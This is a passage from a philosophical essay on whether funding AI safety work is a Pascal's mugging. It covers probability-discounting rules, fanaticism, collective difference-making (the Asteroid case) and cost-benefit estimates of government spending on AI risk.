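Pure AI safety beats the nets because a two-point difference in risk is large enough to count. The nets beat mixed AI safety because Shivani ignores a one-point difference and the nets save more lives. Mixed AI safety beats pure AI safety for the same reason, so her preferences form a cycle. She can avoid the cycle by considering all three options at once, and then the nets win. But if she then learns that the mixed option is unavailable, she should switch from the nets to pure AI safety, even though she would not have chosen the mixed option.

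### When a high baseline risk matters

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the probability of extinction is 0.2, the probability of a good future is 0.8, and an act shifts 10^-8 of probability from extinction to the good future. If extinction has a value of 0 and the good future has a value of V, the act's expected value is 10^-8 × V.

A tail discounter with a threshold of 1% cuts 0.01 from each end. Without the act, that leaves 0.19 for extinction and 0.79 for the good future. With the act, it leaves 0.19 − 10^-8 and 0.79 + 10^-8. The whole shift survives, and because the remaining probabilities have to add to one, the act's value rises slightly:

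10^-8 × V ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.02 × 10^-8 × V

A state discounter with the same threshold ignores the state in which the act matters, because its probability is 10^-8. The act is then worth nothing, so any downside makes it a bad choice.

Under tail discounting, therefore, a high p(doom) is enough to show that AI safety work isn't a Pascal's mugging. The same is true under naive discounting if people treat extinction as a single outcome, but not under state discounting, where only p matters.

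This does little to help the defence, because tail discounting still requires giving in to some muggings. In Thornley's coin case, heaven and hell each have a probability of about one half, so the rule discounts neither them nor the tiny shift that the stranger offers, and it implies that you should hand over your wallet. Pascal should also buy the pint in the pub, since humanity already faces a substantial risk of extinction from other causes. He can refuse the stranger from the Seventh Dimension, at least if he counts only his own happy days, because the promised reward is at the very top of the range of outcomes, which the rule ignores. A rule meant to stop muggings should presumably stop all three, but this one stops only the mugger who promises something better than anything Pascal could otherwise expect.

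Kosonen describes a variant that stops the others. For each state, the person works out how much better or worse an option is than doing nothing. They then order these differences from the largest loss to the largest gain and ignore those at both ends. For AI safety work, the one huge gain has probability p and falls in the ignored tail, so the result is the same as under state discounting.

Tarsney's measure of how Pascalian a choice is appears to work in this way. For the $1 million choice, a tiny cut is enough to change which option is better, in line with his estimates of p. If he had trimmed whole futures, the shift in the invented example would remain until the cut reached 0.2 and removed extinction. The choice would then score 0.6 instead of almost 1, and would hardly look Pascalian.

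### Ordinary precautions and money pumps

Rules that ignore a small p also seem to imply that ordinary precautions are unnecessary. On one rough estimate, crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each crossing and each short drive would never have a reason to look or to wear a seatbelt. Yet a person who crossed a road without looking every day for 60 years would have about a 1 in 6 chance of injury.

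Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith reply, as Kosonen reports, that a person should evaluate similar choices together and ignore the risk only if the total is below the threshold. Under this rule, people still have reason to take road safety precautions, and pilots probably still have reason to practise emergency drills, since a pilot may fly thousands of times. A donor's total can still be too small. Someone who gives $10,000 to AI safety every year for 40 years has a total chance of about 1 in 2.4 million at the current estimate, which is only a seventeenth of Condorcet's threshold. For a researcher, grouping the years can change the result. A 40-year career with a p of 16 in a million passes Condorcet's test as a whole, but each year of it fails, so a researcher who decided one year at a time would never start.

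The evidence behind the probabilities may explain the difference between seatbelts and AI work better than their size does. Police and hospitals count road injuries, while estimates of p for AI work rely on guesses about how much the work helps. A rule against speculative probabilities could count against AI work without counting against seatbelts, but it would need a way to measure how speculative a probability is, which a threshold for small probabilities doesn't provide.

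Kosonen's main objection to tail discounting is that it exposes people to money pumps, sequences of trades in which someone pays for what they could have kept for free. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a ticket has a 1.5% chance of winning 1,000 units. The cut leaves about a 0.5% chance of winning, so the ticket is worth about 5 units and a tail discounter prefers it to a sure payment of 1 unit. Now suppose a coin is tossed first, and tails cancels both the ticket and the payment. Before the toss, the ticket has only a 0.75% chance of winning, which the cut removes, so the discounter pays a small fee to swap it for the payment. If the coin lands heads, they pay another fee to swap back. They end up with their original ticket and less money. They could avoid this by committing in advance not to swap back, but then they would have to keep the payment even though they now prefer the ticket under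 their own rule.

### Stochastic dominance and the dispute over fanaticism

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes a theory with no fixed threshold. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney thinks people must reject dominated options and may otherwise choose as they like. On this view, people may rationally take Pascalian long shots but don't have to.

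A gift to AI safety, considered alone, doesn't dominate malaria nets, because the nets are far more likely to save at least one life. But people who care about the total value in the world are also uncertain about the value of everything their choice can't affect, such as how well the lives of all past humans and animals went. Nobody knows that value to within billions of lives' worth. Saving 2.5 lives for certain therefore raises the chance of reaching a typical level of total value by only about 2.5 divided by the spread of this uncertainty. A gift that adds an enormous amount of value with probability p raises that chance by about p. If p is larger than 2.5 divided by the spread, and the uncertainty has suitably long tails, the gift can become dominant.

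With a spread of a billion lives, the gift passes only if p is at least about 2.5 in a billion. The newer estimate for $10,000 (about 10 in a billion) passes, but the older one (0.1 in a billion) fails. If only one in a hundred worlds saved from AI goes on to have an enormous future, the newer estimate fails too. A wider spread lowers the minimum p, and uncertainty about animals could make the spread much wider. This is why Tarsney regards cases like his own as borderline. A donor's duty to support AI safety could therefore depend on how unsure they are about the lives of animals that died long ago. Tarsney admits that this sounds implausible at first, but defends it.

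Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, counts a similar dependence on remote events as a reason to accept fanaticism. In his example, $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or buy a tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome. He argues that people who always choose the sure thing in such cases must either let events in ancient Egypt affect their choices or rank gambles one way while knowing they would rank them differently if they learned more. Another argument for fanaticism uses a series of trades. A dying person has a ticket for some extra years of happy life, and a devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1% cut in the chance that the ticket works. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance is below 1 in 10^21 and the person will almost certainly die that night. Anyone who stops along the way turns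 down a vast gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, and anyone who approves of every trade but prefers the first ticket to the last has inconsistent preferences.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that the opposite view also has problems. Suppose there are a million equally likely states, each on a different rung of a ladder with a million rungs, where each rung up is a substantial improvement. Someone offers to move every state up one rung, except the one at the top, which falls to the bottom. A person who always prefers a nearly certain benefit to avoiding a 1 in a million chance of disaster, however bad, will accept this offer and every repeat of it. After a million offers, each of which they considered an improvement, every state is back where it began. So a rule that always puts some sure benefit ahead of a small enough cut in AI risk must either rank options in a circle, sometimes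 fail to prefer a certain better outcome to a certain worse one, or assume that some outcomes can't be improved.

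## Individual and collective chances of making a difference

Suppose an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, and a million defence stations can each fire one missile at it. Each missile has an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, and firing costs the operator a small sum. If all the stations fire, the chance that at least one missile works is 99.3%. But if every operator uses Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768, each treats a 1 in 200,000 chance as zero and sees no benefit to justify the cost. Nobody fires, and the asteroid almost certainly kills everyone.

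Kosonen describes this case, without the numbers, in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, and calls it Asteroid in her thesis. It is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called an each-we dilemma, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by those standards. Unlike people in a prisoner's dilemma, who do worse together because each pursues a separate interest, the operators in Asteroid are altruists who all want the same thing.

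According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that slowing down won't change what happens, and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it keeps racing. If all the companies wanted only the safest outcome, and each ignored the small chance that its own restraint would matter, they would be in an each-we dilemma instead.

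Asteroid is a problem for state discounters because they ignore the state in which their own act matters. Naive discounters fail in a variant with many asteroids, where each asteroid is very unlikely to hit and each station can cover only one. Every operator ignores the asteroid they could stop, although at least one asteroid will probably hit. Tail discounters do better in the original case. With Condorcet's threshold, an operator who expects even one other station to fire has a reason to fire too, because two missiles have a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, which is more than the rule ignores.

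People who maximise expected value can easily justify firing a missile in Asteroid. Even if every other station fires, one more missile has about a 1 in 30 million chance of being the only one that works. With 8 billion people on Earth, firing it saves about 270 lives in expectation.

### Kosonen's argument and the option of accepting the cost

Kosonen uses the case to argue that discounting can't undermine longtermism. If discounters have to take other people's choices into account, they should ask whether everyone facing the choice has a non-negligible chance of making a difference together, a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making. People who work on AI risk plausibly have such a chance together, so discounting gives them no reason to stop. If discounters may ignore what others do, following their rule means letting the asteroid hit, which makes the rule hard to believe.

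A discounter could accept that result as a drawback of discounting. Nobody controls which rule others follow, and one commenter on Kosonen's paper asked why it should matter what would happen if everyone followed the same one. Other theories have drawbacks too. Anyone who maximises expected value without limit has to pay Pascal's mugger, and a discounter might think that worse than failing in a contrived case about asteroids. If so, the No Difference Argument still stands, though the discounting rule behind it looks less attractive.

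Expected value does have an advantage in such cases. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, prove that if people maximise expected value and share the same values and probabilities, nobody has a reason to abandon their best joint plan. Such people can still fail, as when two friends who want to have lunch together but can't phone each other go to different restaurants. But the friends fail because they have false beliefs about each other, whereas state discounters in Asteroid could know exactly what everyone else will do and still not fire. Greaves and colleagues think truly benevolent preferences never lead to this kind of failure, but concede that their argument isn't conclusive.

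Elections make this implication harder to accept, because they are real and have a similar structure. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off. The vote is then worth $3,000 to the country in expectation. A state discounter with Condorcet's threshold must still value the vote's effect on the result at zero. So must every other voter with that threshold, even though the voters together decide who wins. They could still vote out of duty or to show support, but not to get the better candidate elected.

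People may also underrate their influence before they apply any threshold. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (Lewis, Srna and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that people underestimate individual impact on collective problems, so selfishness may not be the only reason they contribute too little.

### What the group's chance can settle

Discounters who accept Collective Difference-Making need an estimate of the group's chance of making a difference. Kosonen uses Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion. That exceeds Condorcet's threshold but is only a tenth of Buffon's, so someone with Buffon's threshold could apply the collective test and still ignore AI risk. The newer estimate of about 1 in 1,000, which assumes a 5% baseline risk, exceeds both thresholds.

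Passing the test removes an objection to joining the group but doesn't provide a reason to join. One way to apply the principle is to evaluate everyone's choices together and stop discounting if the total is above the threshold. Each person then multiplies their own p by what is at stake. In Asteroid, if ten million stations fired instead of one million, the group would be practically certain to succeed, and one more missile would have only about a 1 in 10^27 chance of mattering, so firing it would be a waste.

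Kosonen also mentions lowering the threshold until each-we dilemmas no longer arise. But if there were ten times as many stations, each a tenth as effective, the threshold would have to be ten times lower. No fixed threshold works for every number of stations, and a very low one would make discounting vulnerable to Pascal's mugging again.

Safety measures can also make one another less useful. In an example from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, adding the other would reduce it by only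 0.25. Someone deciding whether to fund the second measure needs the smaller number, just as a newcomer to AI safety needs the marginal estimate.

Adding up chances also doesn't help if the acts do harm on balance. If each donor's gift slightly raises the risk of catastrophe, a thousand donors raise it by more.

### Reasons to count the group

Utilitarians may see no reason to care about the group's chance. They compare the outcomes that their own options might produce, and no operator in Asteroid can fire a million missiles. Kosonen discusses several ways to justify the principle but does not settle on one.

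Some philosophers think that groups have reasons to act, even if their members have never coordinated. On this view, the operators together have a reason to stop the asteroid, so each may have a reason to do their part. The argument is most convincing when enough others are likely to do theirs. An operator who knows that nobody else will fire has no joint effort to contribute to, and someone who thinks the world will neglect AI safety is in a similar position.

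The philosopher Julia Nefsky denies that an act has to make a difference to help. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a Clinton voter who sees her vote as real progress towards electing Clinton but doesn't think it will decide the election. On Nefsky's account, an act can help if it is still open whether the outcome will happen, if the outcome may depend on whether enough people act, and if it is also open whether enough will. AI safety seems to meet these conditions. Asteroid may not be the kind of case Nefsky has in mind, since each missile could stop the asteroid whatever the other stations do.

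In *What is the point of helping?*, James Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account has problematic results in some cases, and that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the reason Nefsky identifies. A donor also needs to know how strong the reason is. Shivani, who was choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, could help with either. If her reason to help is proportional to the expected benefit, her tiny p matters again. If it isn't, she can't use the account to decide how to divide her money.

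Under rule consequentialism, people should follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule to fire at asteroids would save the world, and Kosonen presumes that a rule to reduce existential risk would also have good consequences. Critics can repeat the earlier objection that one person's choice doesn't make everyone else accept the rule.

Evidential decision theory leads to a different response to that complaint. It recommends the act a person would be most pleased to learn they had chosen, counting what the choice indicates about other people as well as what it causes, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. If the operators think alike, one operator's decision to fire is evidence that many others will fire, so the asteroid will probably miss.

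AI donors would need to think that their own decision is fairly strong evidence of what hundreds or thousands of similar people will do. At the current estimate of a 1 in 96 million chance for a $10,000 gift, about 660 such gifts would reach Condorcet's threshold and 9,600 would reach Buffon's. The commenter on Kosonen's paper doubted that such correlations matter enough unless one includes similar agents across a vast multiverse, though he thought it fairly likely that we live in one.

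### Who counts, and what they are facing

Collective Difference-Making also needs a way to decide who belongs to the group. Kosonen asks whether the group includes small children, animals, aliens and AI systems. Under evidential decision theory, agents count in proportion to how similar they are to the person choosing. Another option is to count only people engaged in a common project, such as the AI safety movement.

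The original problem returns if the group is narrow. In a second version of Asteroid, each planet has its own asteroid and one defence station with a tiny chance of success. If the operators ignore other planets, none of them fires and every planet is lost, but if they consider all the planets together, they fire and some planet will probably survive. However, a group that includes every agent in the universe may be so large that nobody is ever allowed to ignore a small probability.

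Counting distant agents also has the odd result that a lone operator on Earth should ignore a 1 in 200,000 chance, but should fire on learning that enough operators in another galaxy face similar choices, even though nothing on Earth has changed. Wilkinson similarly objects that rejecting fanaticism can make choices depend on facts about ancient Egypt. Discounters can reduce this dependence by counting fewer agents, but then they face more each-we dilemmas.

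They also have to estimate how many people face such choices, which Kosonen thinks may be impossible. Suppose there is a tiny chance that countless others do. Ignoring that chance leads to a small estimate, which supports ignoring it, while taking it seriously leads to a large estimate, which supports taking it seriously. Kosonen also leaves open whether the others have to act or only face the choice, and whether their choices must concern the same danger. For example, a donor who imagines $1 billion in combined donations needs to know whether that total still counts if the other donors keep their money.

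### Independent and shared chances

The group's chance is much larger than the individual's only if the attempts are sufficiently independent. If n people each have an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

which approaches 1 as n grows. Kosonen contrasts this with a googolplex of people who all pay the same mugger from the Seventh Dimension. Either he has magical powers or he doesn't, so if he is lying, he is lying to all of them. The chance that anyone gets the reward is no higher than it was for the first person, and Collective Difference-Making lets them all refuse.

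AI safety lies between these cases. Research groups can try different methods, and campaigners can approach different governments, so one may succeed where another fails. But the technical attempts all fail if alignment is impossible in the time available, and they were all unnecessary if AI would have been safe anyway.

Shared uncertainty puts an upper limit on a group's chance of success, as a variant of Asteroid shows. Suppose all the missiles share a design that has only a 10% chance of working. If the design works, each missile has a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, so its overall chance is still 1 in 200,000. When a million stations fire, the group's chance is about 10% instead of 99%, which is still far above any of the proposed thresholds. For shared uncertainty to bring AI safety below Buffon's threshold, a sceptic would have to think there is less than a 1 in 10,000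 chance that the outcome depends on human effort. With the mugger, the shared uncertainty is whether he has magic, and the probability that he does is tiny.

### Wanting one's own act to matter

Some people may still want better odds for their own contribution even after learning that their group has a good chance. Greaves and colleagues describe Evie, a donor who can give $1,000 to global health or to reducing extinction risk. She accepts that reducing extinction risk has the higher expected value, but thinks the chance that her money prevents extinction may be one in a trillion trillion. (The newer AI estimates imply about 1 in 960 million for the same sum.) Many people in her position choose global health and say they are averse to risk.

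Aversion to risk for the world doesn't explain that choice, and might even favour spending more to prevent extinction. Evie has to be averse to the risk that she herself makes no difference. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, a fair coin decides how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option B is better for the world because it offers equal chances of 10 and 21, while A offers equal chances of 10 and 20. But A improves on doing nothing by 10 however the coin lands, while B improves on it by either 0 or 21. Someone averse enough to making no difference will choose A.

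Two such people can also defeat their common aim. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe option, which saves two lives but has a slight harmful side effect, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky options would succeed, so if both take the risk, four people live and there is no side effect. But neither wants an even chance of having saved nobody, so both choose the safe option, which also saves four people in total but causes the harm. They could avoid this by caring about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should stop at two people, and suspect that widening it leads back to caring about how good the world is.

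They suggest that the underlying motive is often a wish for a meaningful life. If Evie's $1,000 changes nothing, her sacrifice may seem pointless. This is understandable, but if she finds meaning in being benevolent, a preference that conflicts with benevolence seems a strange way to get it. Michael St Jules, who has some sympathy for such preferences, adds in *Better difference-making views* that the standard version of them favours whatever counts as the default option. Since almost any act could backfire, it may recommend doing nothing.

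### The case from people now alive

Governments already make decisions for large groups, and they can justify spending on AI risk without counting distant generations. Shulman and Thornley consider a $400 billion US package covering nuclear war, pandemics and AI over ten years. They assume it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction, 1 in 1,000, is above every threshold discussed here and would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, discounted at 7% a year for delay, the benefit would be $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive.

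Their better guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. These numbers are judgments about a whole package, so they don't show that the AI part, which might cost up to $10 billion, is worth funding. On the same assumptions, though, the AI part's benefits to living Americans would cover its cost if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 52,000. Greaves and MacAskill's older figure implies a reduction of 1 in 10,000 for that much money, although over a century rather than a decade.

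After a rough calculation, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models AI spending directly. The central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, half of which is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. In this model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation the size of today's population, the best spending level rises to 29.5% of GDP.

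Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. One per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, almost 170 times what the AI safety funders counted earlier expect to spend in 2026. But in 33.1% of the simulations, optimal spending was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it.

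Shulman and Thornley think governments should use this kind of analysis instead of longtermism, which could justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject. They expect this approach to achieve almost as much, because the most effective measures would already pass. It would provide less support for refuges meant to help a few survivors rebuild civilisation, unless citizens were willing to pay for them out of concern for future people. Concern for people alive today can also justify taking risks with AI. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. People alive today might die waiting for the cures, while a delay of a few decades would have very little effect on the far future.

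A public investment can be good overall but not worthwhile for the individuals who work to bring it about. Shulman and Thornley point out that each of them bears much of the burden and receives only a small part of the benefit, so the work falls mostly to altruists. But an altruist who is a state discounter with Condorcet's threshold would ignore the 1 in 960,000 chance of making a difference with a $1 million gift, even if all the beneficiaries were alive today.
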